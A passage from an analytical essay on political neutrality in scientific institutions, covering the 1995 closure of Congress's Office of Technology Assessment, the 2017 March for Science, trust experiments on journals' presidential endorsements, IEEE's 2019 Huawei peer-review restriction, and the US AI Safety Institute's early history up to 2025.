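That year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted." OTA's improved procedures had not satisfied such critics, probably because they still disliked the findings. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said in 2016 that the analysts saw that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed, so they said so." The 1988 findings were more qualified than that, but they cast doubt on a Republican president's favorite program and helped Democrats argue for scaling it back, as any competent study might have.

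### The vote to close it

In 1992 Gibbons agreed to become science adviser to Bill Clinton, a Democrat, and took several senior OTA staff to the White House. Two years later Republicans won both chambers of Congress, including the House for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. According to *On the Edge*, a 1995 bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA had 190 employees and cost $22 million, about 1% of that budget.

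The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board in the new Congress, so half the board was missing when the fight over the office began. Houghton, who was in line to chair the board, proposed cutting OTA's budget to $15 million and moving its work into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted the plan as an amendment, 228–201, then rejected the amended proposal by one vote. Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that after an uproar the leaders agreed to hold the vote again, and the plan passed 220–204.

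In the Senate, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed a similar amendment to save OTA. His co-sponsors included Kennedy and two Republicans who had served on the board, Hatch and Ted Stevens of Alaska. In 1984, Hatch had asked for the ethics investigation, and Stevens had warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by entering such partisan disputes. The Senate rejected the amendment 54–45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

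House and Senate negotiators agreed on July 27 to end OTA's funding, apart from $3.6 million to shut it down, and it closed at the end of September. The House plan would have funded a smaller OTA with $15 million from the Library of Congress. The negotiators restored money to the Library in the final bill, according to a summary on govinfo, the government's document site, so closing the office saved Congress little or nothing more than shrinking it would have. The year before, one OTA study of the Social Security Administration's computers had helped Congress save several hundred million dollars.

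### Why Congress closed it

The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill, said other agencies "can do the same thing as OTA", though he admitted that the office had "done a good job." In the Congressional Record (1995), Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who led the Senate effort, objected that an OTA report on health spending had little to do with technology, and that the office had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Hollings replied that OTA could study only what committees asked for, and that the chairmen already favored the collider and did not want a study.

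Senator Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat, had raised the complaint about duplication in 1979, before the Republican majority. But the Senate Appropriations Committee, while recommending closure, opposed moving OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service. It said the two bodies were so different that a merger would "substantially harm" the Service. It is hard to see how OTA's work could be redundant if it was too different to absorb. Critics had a better case about speed, since studies usually took 18 months to two years. The director, Roger Herdman, conceded that reports sometimes arrived after Congress had acted, but he was already trying to shorten the process.

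There is more direct evidence that the cut was symbolic. R Street's *Fact Sheet* quotes the Heritage Foundation's argument at the time that OTA did "good work and useful work", but that closing it would "make the job of eliminating other government functions far easier." The small sum at stake fits this motive.

Perceived bias is harder to measure because few Republicans cited it publicly. The New Atlantis, in an article that favored reviving the office, reports that many leading Republicans privately thought OTA too liberal to keep funding and still resented its missile-defense reports. They had some grounds for thinking it liberal. Former employees told the magazine that the staff was "80 to 90 percent Democratic", and one said that left-of-center views subtly influenced many reports. But several Republicans who knew the office well defended it, including Curt Weldon, who chaired the House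 subcommittee on military research. A reputation for bias can't fully explain the loss of funding if Hatch and Stevens were willing to overlook it.

Most members had no such experience of OTA. It worked mainly for committee leaders, and the large class of new Republicans had barely heard of it. Congressional Quarterly called it "an easy kill" because it had "no large, protective constituency". Gibbons made much the same point to the New York Times: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one" (Leary 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

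The wish for a symbolic cut probably explains why the vote came in 1995, and OTA was the target because it lacked a constituency. Suspicion of bias made the choice easier for Republicans. The rules had worked fairly well for the reports, which both sides often quoted in floor debates. But the rules could not protect the office, which needed a new appropriation every year, and some of them weakened it. Limiting requests to committee leaders kept the work manageable but gave other members little reason to care about OTA. Peterson's ban on placing aides was right, but it also removed one reason a senator might have fought for the budget.

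### Attempts at revival

Rush Holt, who entered Congress in 1999, tried for about a decade to bring the office back. In 2001, his bill to restore its funding had 87 co-sponsors, almost all Democrats. His 2004 amendment to create a similar center within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, failed 115–252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Later attempts to restart OTA itself failed 191–236 in 2017 and 195–217 in 2018, with the 2018 vote largely on party lines, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law did not include the money.

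Members of Congress still disagreed about OTA's missile-defense work 24 years after the office closed. At a House hearing in December 2019, Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, cited Heritage's 1984 paper on the alleged leak of missile-defense secrets. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, said that reading OTA's report could have saved taxpayers $25 billion, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

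GAO took over some of OTA's work, starting with a 2002 pilot study of biometric technology for border control. It had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020, fewer than OTA had produced in a typical year. At Congress's direction, GAO created a larger science and technology office in 2019, with plans to grow from 49 staff to as many as 140. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, told the December hearing that GAO had been slow to build this capacity. Critics also point out that auditors are trained to look back at programs, while OTA tried to anticipate problems.

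Unlike OTA, GAO does much other work that Congress relies on, so a member who dislikes one of its technology reports can't easily abolish it. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the office, and questioned whether it would sustain a revived one. As of April 2020, Congress had not repealed the 1972 act, so to reopen OTA it would need only to appropriate the money and appoint a new board, again with six members from each party.

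## Scientific journals and societies in elections, 2017–2026

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) tried to stay neutral by making no recommendations. Scientific societies outside the government have more freedom, and in 2017 more than 100 of them backed the March for Science, which demanded policies without endorsing a party. In 2020, several journals went further and told readers how to vote. Social scientists have measured how the march and the journals' advice affected public trust, so the evidence here is better than it is for the atomic scientists or OTA.

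### The March for Science

On April 22, 2017, three months after Donald Trump took office, an estimated 100,000 people joined the March for Science in Washington, and others joined more than 600 marches elsewhere. In their *Mission, Principles, and Goals*, the organizers called themselves a "diverse, nonpartisan group" and asked for well-funded research and evidence-based policies. In a statement quoted in The Washington Times, they wrote, "While this march is explicitly nonpartisan, it is political."

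That position is coherent, since the march named no candidate and the next federal election was a year and a half away. But it was difficult to defend because backers admitted that the march would not have happened without Trump's election, according to Physics Today's *What to expect at the March for Science*. Elias Zerhouni, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, told reporters that there would be no march if the administration valued science, but insisted that the dispute was "not one administration versus another."

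A group can protest against the government in power without being partisan. The atomic scientists had fought a Democratic president's bill in 1945 with help from senators of both parties, the Democrat Brien McMahon and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg. The march's partners, by contrast, included labor unions and NextGen Climate, which the Democratic donor Tom Steyer funded.

Few Republicans marched. Pielke cites a survey of marchers at three locations in which about 72% of the 110 scientists identified as Democrats and one as a Republican. In The American Prospect (2018), the sociologists Dana Fisher and Scott Frickel reported similar results from a random sample of marchers in Washington. Of the 39 scientists in the sample, 95% had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and none for Trump. Five of the 149 other marchers had voted for Trump. American scientists lean Democratic, so any large gathering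 of them would include few Republicans, but probably a larger share than one in 110.

Pielke calls the march "stealth partisan advocacy" at best. That seems too harsh on the marchers, who said openly that they were being political and did little to hide their opinion of the president. The phrase is a fairer description of the societies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that endorsed the event on behalf of all their members on the assurance that it was nonpartisan.

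Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same online panel three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, while opinions of scientific research hardly changed. Other news, rather than the march, could have caused these changes, though that is unlikely within five days. The study also can't show how long they lasted.

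Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists' Causes* (May 2017) found that 60% of Democrats but 31% of Republicans expected the protests to make policymakers rely more on experts.

### Nature's endorsement and Zhang's experiment

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Scientific American had already done so, in its first endorsement in 175 years. The New England Journal of Medicine called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and urged voters to remove them, but did not name Biden, as Scientific American reported at the time. Springer Nature, a commercial publisher, owns Nature and Scientific American, so the rule barring American charities from campaigning did not apply to them.

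A journal can endorse a candidate in its editorial pages without corrupting its research papers. Philosophers of science use the term "value-free ideal" for the rule that moral and political values should not influence how scientists judge a hypothesis. Hicks (2023), in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*, pointed out that Nature did not break this rule, because it made a plainly political argument that Trump had made bad decisions and Biden would make better ones. The editorial was not stealth advocacy either, since readers could not mistake it for a research finding. The more serious objection is that readers who disagree about the candidate may stop trusting the journal about everything else.

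*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021. Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online and asked whom they would choose if they could vote again. About 55% preferred Biden and 35% preferred Trump, so Biden supporters were overrepresented. Zhang randomly assigned half the participants to read a short summary of Nature's endorsement, with a screenshot of the editorial and a link to it, and the other half to read a message in the same format about Nature's new visual design. Both messages included a reminder that Nature is among the world's most prestigious scientific journals. Zhang excluded people who preferred another candidate, leaving 3,885 for the analysis.

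The table shows how reading about the endorsement changed the answers, compared with reading about the design. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers varied across the sample. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
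| Asked for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Biden uses science better than Trump | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who had read about the design, Trump supporters rated Nature's knowledge 0.39 lower than Biden supporters did. The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' rating by more than twice that amount. Those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had assumed Nature had made one. Zhang infers that the message worked by giving people new information about the journal, because if it had only put them in a political mood, it should have affected both groups about equally.

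The vaccine question was meant to detect a change in behavior. The Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading, and participants could request articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. They could choose Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design requested Nature's article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement, a 38% drop. The result shows that Nature lost readers on a subject that could affect their health, but not that they went without the information, because they could still choose the Mayo Clinic.

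Nature's endorsement of Biden barely changed how participants in Zhang's study compared him with Trump on the pandemic and the use of science, the main subjects of the message they had read. Zhang did not measure votes because the election had taken place nine months earlier.

### What a survey experiment can show

Zhang assigned the messages at random, so the endorsement message very probably caused the differences between the groups. The experiment does not measure how much trust Nature lost in 2020, because everyone in the treatment group read about the endorsement. Conservative outlets covered the journals' endorsements widely, but many Americans probably never heard of Nature's. Zhang acknowledges this limit and claims only that an endorsement can do such damage.

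Participants also answered soon after reading, and nobody asked them again a month later, so their distrust may have faded. The experiment can't separate the effect of endorsing Biden from the effect of criticizing Trump, because the comparison message did neither. An editorial like the New England Journal's, which criticized without endorsing, might have reduced trust less, or just as much.

The finding that nobody was persuaded has weaknesses. By August 2021 Americans had had years to make up their minds about Trump and Biden, and the analysis left out people who wanted neither, some of whom might have been the easiest to persuade before the election.

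Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran Zhang's analysis on the original data. They wrote their paper, *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, for the Institute for Replication, which rechecks published research. They got the same results, with trivial exceptions. The loss of trust in Nature held up when they changed the method, but they found weaker evidence that the endorsement had reduced trust in scientists generally.

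Newer experiments also support the wider effect on trust in science. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, ran three experiments with 6,281 people. Some read a neutral description of a journal, and others read the same description along with excerpts from what the journal had published about the 2020 or 2024 candidates. People who read the excerpts trusted science less as an institution. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and moderates and hardly changed among liberals. This suggests that a journal may lose the trust of moderates as well as readers who were already hostile. It is still unknown whether moderates' trust remains lower a year later.

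### Why Nature did it again

Nature's editors responded to Zhang's study in March 2023, the same week a sister journal published it. They wrote that when candidates have a record of causing harm, dismiss facts and threaten scholarly autonomy, "it becomes important to speak up", according to Quillette's *The State of Nature* (2023). They had judged in 2020 that "silence was not an option", and they promised to endorse again when necessary. In 2024, Nature and Scientific American both endorsed Kamala Harris. Some scientists complained about Scientific American's endorsement, as they had in 2020, according to Ball's *Should science be free from politics*.

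The editors also argued that inaction does harm. Zhang told The Washington Times (2023) that this was wrong, at least according to the data. Zhang has the better case if endorsements are meant to change how people vote. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank critical of the journal, concluded that a journal should stay silent if it cannot sway voters but can lose their trust.

An endorsement could also serve to put on record that a candidate threatens research. Editors with that purpose can accept a loss of trust, and a survey showing that loss would not prove them wrong. Hyde, in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, examines arguments that scientists cannot avoid political involvement and finds them insufficient except in rare cases. Nature's editors would presumably answer that Trump is one of those cases.

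The editors' criteria do not mention party, and a Democrat could in principle fail them. But both endorsements went to Democrats, so a Republican reader has only the editors' word that they would apply the criteria equally to a Democrat. Backing one party's nominee in two consecutive elections is partisan conduct, even if the reasons are good. The IRS takes a similar view of charities that rate candidates by nonpartisan criteria.

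### Political posts and policy advocacy

Scientists can lose credibility without endorsing a candidate. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) analyzed the posts of 97,737 American academics on Twitter from 2016 to 2022. Of these academics, 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then made up profiles of scientists, with political posts based on real ones, and asked 1,700 Americans to rate them. They repeated the experiment with another 2,000.

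On average, respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible. They rated moderately Democratic scientists 7% lower and moderately Republican ones 9% lower. For strongly partisan scientists, the penalties were 11% for Democrats and 39% for Republicans. In a separate survey, 135 journalists rated Republican scientists 33% below neutral ones. They rated Democratic scientists only 5% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

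These averages combine two groups with different preferences. Democratic respondents trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, while Republican respondents generally favored moderately Republican scientists. Neutrality scored highest on average because it put off neither group very much. A scientist who needs the trust of only one party therefore gains little by staying neutral, and may even lose trust. An organization that has to bring the same request to a Democratic government and then a Republican one has much more to gain from neutrality.

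Advocating a policy seems to damage credibility less than endorsing a candidate does. A randomized experiment with a national sample, published in 2017 by John Kotcher and colleagues, suggested that advocacy might not lower the public's opinion of scientists (The Rewilding Institute, *Study finds public will tolerate scientists as advocates*, 2017). Zhang writes that in this experiment, advocacy on climate policy had little or no effect on the credibility of the scientists involved or of scientists in general.

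Zhang explains the difference using Donner's 2014 scale, on which the risk to a scientist's reputation rises with the degree of advocacy. Asking for a specific policy ranks lower than telling people how to vote to get it. In a plain-language account of the endorsement study, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang adds that "constraints need not be straitjackets" and that scientists can still speak on polarized issues.

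These findings are encouraging for organizations that lobby without endorsing candidates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kotcher's team studied climate scientists and Zhang studied a journal, four years apart. A direct comparison would test a policy statement and an endorsement from the same source in one experiment. Alabrese and colleagues also note that, as an exception in Kotcher's results, climate scientists did lose credibility when they supported nuclear power. The specific policy scientists advocate may therefore matter as much as whether they advocate at all.

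Alabrese and colleagues found that even when economists only posted findings on a politically charged subject and showed no party affiliation, respondents whose politics the findings contradicted trusted the economists less. The March for Science asked only for policies and still polarized opinion. A demand for better policy will sound partisan to many people if one president provoked it and almost everyone making it voted for that president's opponent.

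Advocacy can also stop an institution from giving advice. In 2006 Pielke interviewed Frank Press, who had been president of the National Academy of Sciences when Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. When Pielke asked why the Academy had never studied the program, Press replied that roughly 60% of its members had signed a petition against it. He thought politicians would dismiss any report, even one from a balanced committee, because the Academy seemed to have already taken a position.

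The Academy as a body had not taken a side, but Press believed that its members had ruined its chance to be heard. He may have been right that politicians would dismiss a report, but it is less clear that the petition would have been the reason. Republican senators also attacked OTA's studies of the program, even though OTA had a bipartisan board.

### Did advocacy cause the party gap in trust?

All these experiments took place when Republicans already trusted scientists less than Democrats did. The timing of that gap fits poorly with some people's claim that scientists' politics caused it. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, according to Harvard Kennedy School. That was within about a decade of scientists' 1964 campaign against Barry Goldwater. If the campaign damaged scientists' standing among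 Republicans, the damage had faded or was too small to make Republicans less confident than Democrats. The present gap emerged around 2005–10, according to Pearson's 2026 Nature feature, *The surprising truth about trust in science*. That was years before the march and the 2020 editorials, but after some other political activity by scientists.

*Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation based on more than 50 years of surveys. Throughout that time, women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, and people with less education or lower incomes have trusted scientists less than others have. Many people in these groups, especially the religious and those without degrees, moved toward the Republican Party, while people with degrees moved toward the Democrats.

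This kind of sorting can create a gap between the parties even if nobody changes their mind about scientists. Suppose that 40% of religious voters and 60% of secular voters have a great deal of confidence in scientists, and that each party has 50 religious and 50 secular voters. The share with a great deal of confidence is then 50% in both parties. If 30 religious Democrats become Republicans and 30 secular Republicans become Democrats, the share falls to 44% among Republicans and rises to 56% among Democrats. In real surveys over the past two decades, the share has also risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans.

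Sorting cannot explain the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists during the pandemic, however. In a Pew survey of 5,111 adults, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists (Kennedy and Kikuchi 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). The Republican share had fallen from 85% in April 2020 to 63% by December 2021. Voters don't change parties fast enough to cause a 22-point drop in 20 months, so many Republicans must have changed their minds.

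The journals made their endorsements during that period, but the endorsements are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. Pew's figure for Republicans was 77% in November 2020, a few weeks after Nature's editorial, so most of the decline came in the following year. Republican confidence also barely changed after the 2024 endorsements, from 66% in October 2024, around the time that Nature and Scientific American backed Harris, to 65% a year later. An effect as large as Zhang's would probably show up in national polls if most Republicans had heard about the endorsements and their distrust had lasted and spread to scientists generally, so at least one of those things probably did not happen.

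Other explanations for the decline in confidence in scientists fit the timing better. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pearson that people often object more to the policies that follow from science, such as pandemic restrictions, than to the science itself. Confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell between 2020 and 2023, so part of the decline was not specific to scientists. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat dates part of the problem to the mid-1990s, when some politicians found they could win support by casting academics as an out-of-touch elite.

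A University of Amsterdam study of 7,800 American adults also makes it harder to blame advocacy alone for conservatives' distrust of science. CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests* reports that they distrusted even fields that contribute to economic growth, which they usually value. One might expect them not to distrust those fields if they were reacting only to medical journals and climate activists, but the experiments on endorsements suggest that distrust can spread from a few journals to science in general.

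Sorting does not rule out an effect from advocacy, because advocacy could have sped up the sorting. People choose a party partly by looking at who else belongs to it, and a graduate who sees scientists marching against a Republican president may conclude that graduates belong with the Democrats. The size of this effect would be hard to measure. Most likely, advocacy has slightly widened a gap that began for other reasons.

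As graduates move toward the Democrats, a scientific society's membership becomes more Democratic even if its rules and publications stay the same, and its leaders may then misjudge Republicans. Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats think the partisan gap in trust is more than twice its real size. About two-thirds of Republicans still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and more than a third of the Trump supporters in Zhang's comparison group asked to read Nature. An editor who believes that Republicans have already given up on science will see little to lose in an endorsement.

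The gap has consequences whatever its causes. Trump cited the fall in public confidence in a 2025 executive order, and Pearson reports that the Trump administration has used distrust of science to justify cutting research budgets. Researchers who opposed those policies formed Stand Up for Science, a 501(c)(4) group, in February 2025 and held protests in March 2025 and March 2026. James Druckman, a co-author of the 50-year study, fears that support for science will start "ping-ponging", with one administration building up scientific institutions and the next tearing them down.

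## Two standards bodies: IEEE in 2019 and the US AI Safety Institute in 2025

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. In January 2025 President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His administration renamed the institute and rewrote its list of tasks but kept the testing going. In 2019 IEEE, a professional society that publishes engineering standards, had faced a different kind of political pressure when it obeyed an American trade rule and angered its members in China. Both organizations needed the trust of companies that compete with one another, so neutrality was a practical requirement for them as well as a principle.

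### Why rivals have to trust a standards body

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) publishes the standard behind Wi-Fi, which lets a phone from one company connect to a competitor's router. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, because others do and because they could influence the text. If a company suspects that a rival or a rival's government controls the process, it can back a different standard, and then some phones and routers no longer connect.

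DLA Piper's *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020) reproduces the US government's definition of a proper standards body. Anyone with an interest must be able to take part, no single interest may dominate, and members must be able to see one another's objections and appeal decisions. The body aims for general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. Congress had tried something similar with the Office of Technology Assessment's mixed panels, but that office had to satisfy only two parties in one legislature, whereas IEEE has members in more than 160 countries, some of whose governments are hostile to each other.

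The AI Safety Institute needed a similar kind of trust. It had no power to demand anything from AI companies, so they had to be willing to hand over unreleased models, and each had to believe the staff would not favor a competitor.

### Huawei and IEEE's peer reviewers

Effective May 16, 2019, the Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates to its "entity list", which in effect stops American firms from selling them technology without government approval. Several days later the department issued further licensing rules, one of which mentioned IEEE by name, according to IEEE president José Moura in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE President's Column*. That rule was probably a temporary license that let Americans work with Huawei on 5G mobile standards through recognized bodies. If so, the department had permitted one kind of IEEE work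 with Huawei but left unclear whether other kinds were allowed.

IEEE told its volunteers that Huawei employees could still take part in almost all its activities, including conferences, journal publishing and standards writing. The exception was peer review. American export controls generally do not cover published research, but a manuscript under review is confidential, so an editor who sent one to a Huawei engineer might be exporting technology to a blacklisted company. In late May IEEE asked its volunteers to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers until the government clarified the rules.

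Moura wrote that this affected a small number of people, but social media posts, some repeated by news outlets, described a total ban on Huawei's employees. *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation* (Tang, 2019) reported that the China Computer Federation, the country's leading computer science society, cut ties with one of IEEE's divisions. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University scholar, vowed to stop editing an IEEE journal, according to Sixth Tone's *IEEE Walks Back Restrictions on Huawei-Affiliated Scientists* (2019). On June 2, ten Chinese societies, including the Chinese Institute of Electronics, sent a joint letter urging IEEE to correct its mistake and regain its members' trust.

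IEEE lifted the restriction the same day. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) attributed the reversal to a government clarification and mentioned the "strong backlash" from Chinese scientists. The dates suggest that the clarification decided the matter. On May 31, two days before the ten societies wrote, the Commerce Department had told IEEE that the controls did not apply to its publishing. Earlier protests may have made IEEE press the department harder, but IEEE could not safely restore the reviewers until it had an answer.

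### "Non-political" under American law

In *A message from the IEEE President*, emailed to members on June 2, Moura (2019) called IEEE a "non-political, not-for-profit organization registered in New York" and said it had to obey the laws of the United States and of other places where it operates. IEEE can choose to be non-political, but it can't choose which laws apply to it. An American organization that breaks export controls faces severe penalties, and Moura feared that individual volunteers would face them too.

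Moura evidently thought that obeying the law was the nonpolitical course. Defying the controls on principle would have been a protest against a president's trade policy. IEEE's Chinese members could answer that it had enforced that policy against their colleagues, and that a body with a global membership takes sides when it applies one government's sanctions. Moura was right about IEEE's motives, but its critics were also right about what it had done to a Chinese company's engineers.

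Nobody accused IEEE of favoring Republicans or Democrats. A change of president would not have helped it much, since the Biden administration kept Huawei on the list and went on to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. IEEE was vulnerable because it was registered in New York, and its reputation suffered in one country, China. It was a little like the imaginary Society of Dam Engineers in that a government's decision changed how a large group of people saw it, but unlike the dam engineers, IEEE had also changed its own conduct.

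Moura later apologized for "any miscommunication" but did not concede that the restriction was wrong. That seems about right, because IEEE could hardly ask volunteers to take a legal risk, even for a few days, while its lawyers waited for an answer. But it could have explained the limits of the restriction more clearly at the start, since much of the anger was about a total ban it had never imposed.

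### The 2020 rule and RISC-V's move to Switzerland

The clarification settled the question of peer review but left standards work in doubt. In August 2019 the Commerce Department withdrew the part of the temporary license that covered 5G standards and issued general advice instead, which did not satisfy companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020) that when engineers write a standard, they share drafts and technical notes they don't intend to publish, and that sharing any of these with Huawei might have broken the law. Some American companies held back from standards work that involved Huawei.

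This harmed the side that the controls were supposed to help, because Huawei could go on attending international meetings and proposing its own technology while its American competitors stayed quiet or did not attend. On June 18, 2020, after technology and telecom companies had asked for a fix, the department issued a new rule that let them share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a license if they did so to develop or revise a standard within a standards organization. The new exemption covered all standards, while the withdrawn one had covered only 5G.

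The department argued that the rule served American interests because US companies had to be able to work in these bodies for their proposals to get full consideration. But it used the federal definition of a standards organization, which requires openness, balance and consensus, so the exemption applied only to bodies with neutral procedures. The administration had found that the United States gained from having American and Chinese engineers in the same meeting. Sympathy for Huawei cannot explain the change, since the administration was tightening other restrictions on the company at the time.

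The RISC-V Foundation responded to the same uncertainty by moving its registration from Delaware to Switzerland. The foundation, which had both American and Chinese members, maintained RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, and anyone may design chips that use RISC-V without paying a license fee. The foundation announced the move in November 2019 and became RISC-V International in Switzerland in March 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that the US government had not restricted its work, but that members were worried about political disruption.

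The move to Switzerland gave foreign members some reassurance, but it did not put RISC-V beyond the reach of American law. Export controls apply to American people and companies, and to some American technology, wherever the organization is registered, so a California engineer who contributes to RISC-V has to obey them too. In October 2023, lawmakers of both parties still pressed the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V because they thought it was helping China build its own chips.

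IEEE and RISC-V had the same problem but responded differently, probably because they had different interests to protect. RISC-V was small and young, and it mostly feared that companies abroad would stop building on a design they might one day lose access to. IEEE is a large society with roots in the United States, and moving its registration would have done little for the many Americans who edit its journals. Persuading the government to narrow the rule helped those volunteers and Huawei's engineers, but it left IEEE dependent on the next decision in Washington.

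### The AI Safety Institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, the same week Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that measures things and publishes guidelines but does not regulate. NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards in the 1940s, when its director, the physicist Edward Condon, had to answer loyalty charges.

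According to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test models for new risks and "address known impacts". Its partners would include universities, companies, civil society groups and similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain.

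The administration presented all this as a presidential initiative, in an announcement that began "At the Direction of President Biden". The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House staff. A senior Biden aide told The Washington Times (2024) that Kelly had been a "driving force" behind the executive order. Kelly's background was normal for a political appointment and did not prevent fair testing, but it left the institute's make-up vulnerable from its first months, because a Republican president would inherit an office that a former Biden aide had built to carry out Biden's order.

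Congress gave the institute only $10 million for its first year, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. In May 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategy with three goals, which were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practices, and support the institutions working on AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* names the lack of standard measurements for the most advanced models as one of the main problems the institute hoped to solve.

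The US AI Safety Institute's largest achievement came on August 29, 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement giving it access to major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would test what the models could do, study their risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The companies signed voluntarily, and the next administration wanted to keep these agreements more than any other part of the institute's work.

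### New leaders and new wording, early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order after taking office on January 20, 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly's departure in early February left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain. NIST's director had already left. Two weeks after Kelly announced her departure, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees still on probation, usually in their first year, a group that included most of the institute's staff.

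Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the institute might not survive. Elon Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, because he was leading the administration's drive to cut staff and his companies xAI and Tesla had not joined the big AI companies that were helping with the institute's guidelines. But the administration was firing probationary staff across the government, so the planned cuts are weak evidence that anyone had singled out the institute. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also praised NIST's AI work at a Senate hearing three weeks earlier and promised a "light-touch" approach based on standards.

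In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent a new agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of outside organizations that work with it. In the old agreement, NIST had asked for members with skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST deleted all three terms, along with work on labeling AI-generated content, and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a republished WIRED article.

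A Republican could fairly say that "responsible AI" and "fairness" had been contested political terms too. People disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a program, just as they disagree about what counts as ideological bias. The new agreement replaced words Democrats tended to use with words Republicans tended to use. It would have been easier to defend if NIST had told its partners how to measure ideological bias, because standards agencies usually contribute by turning disputed words into something people can test.

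### The renaming of June 2025

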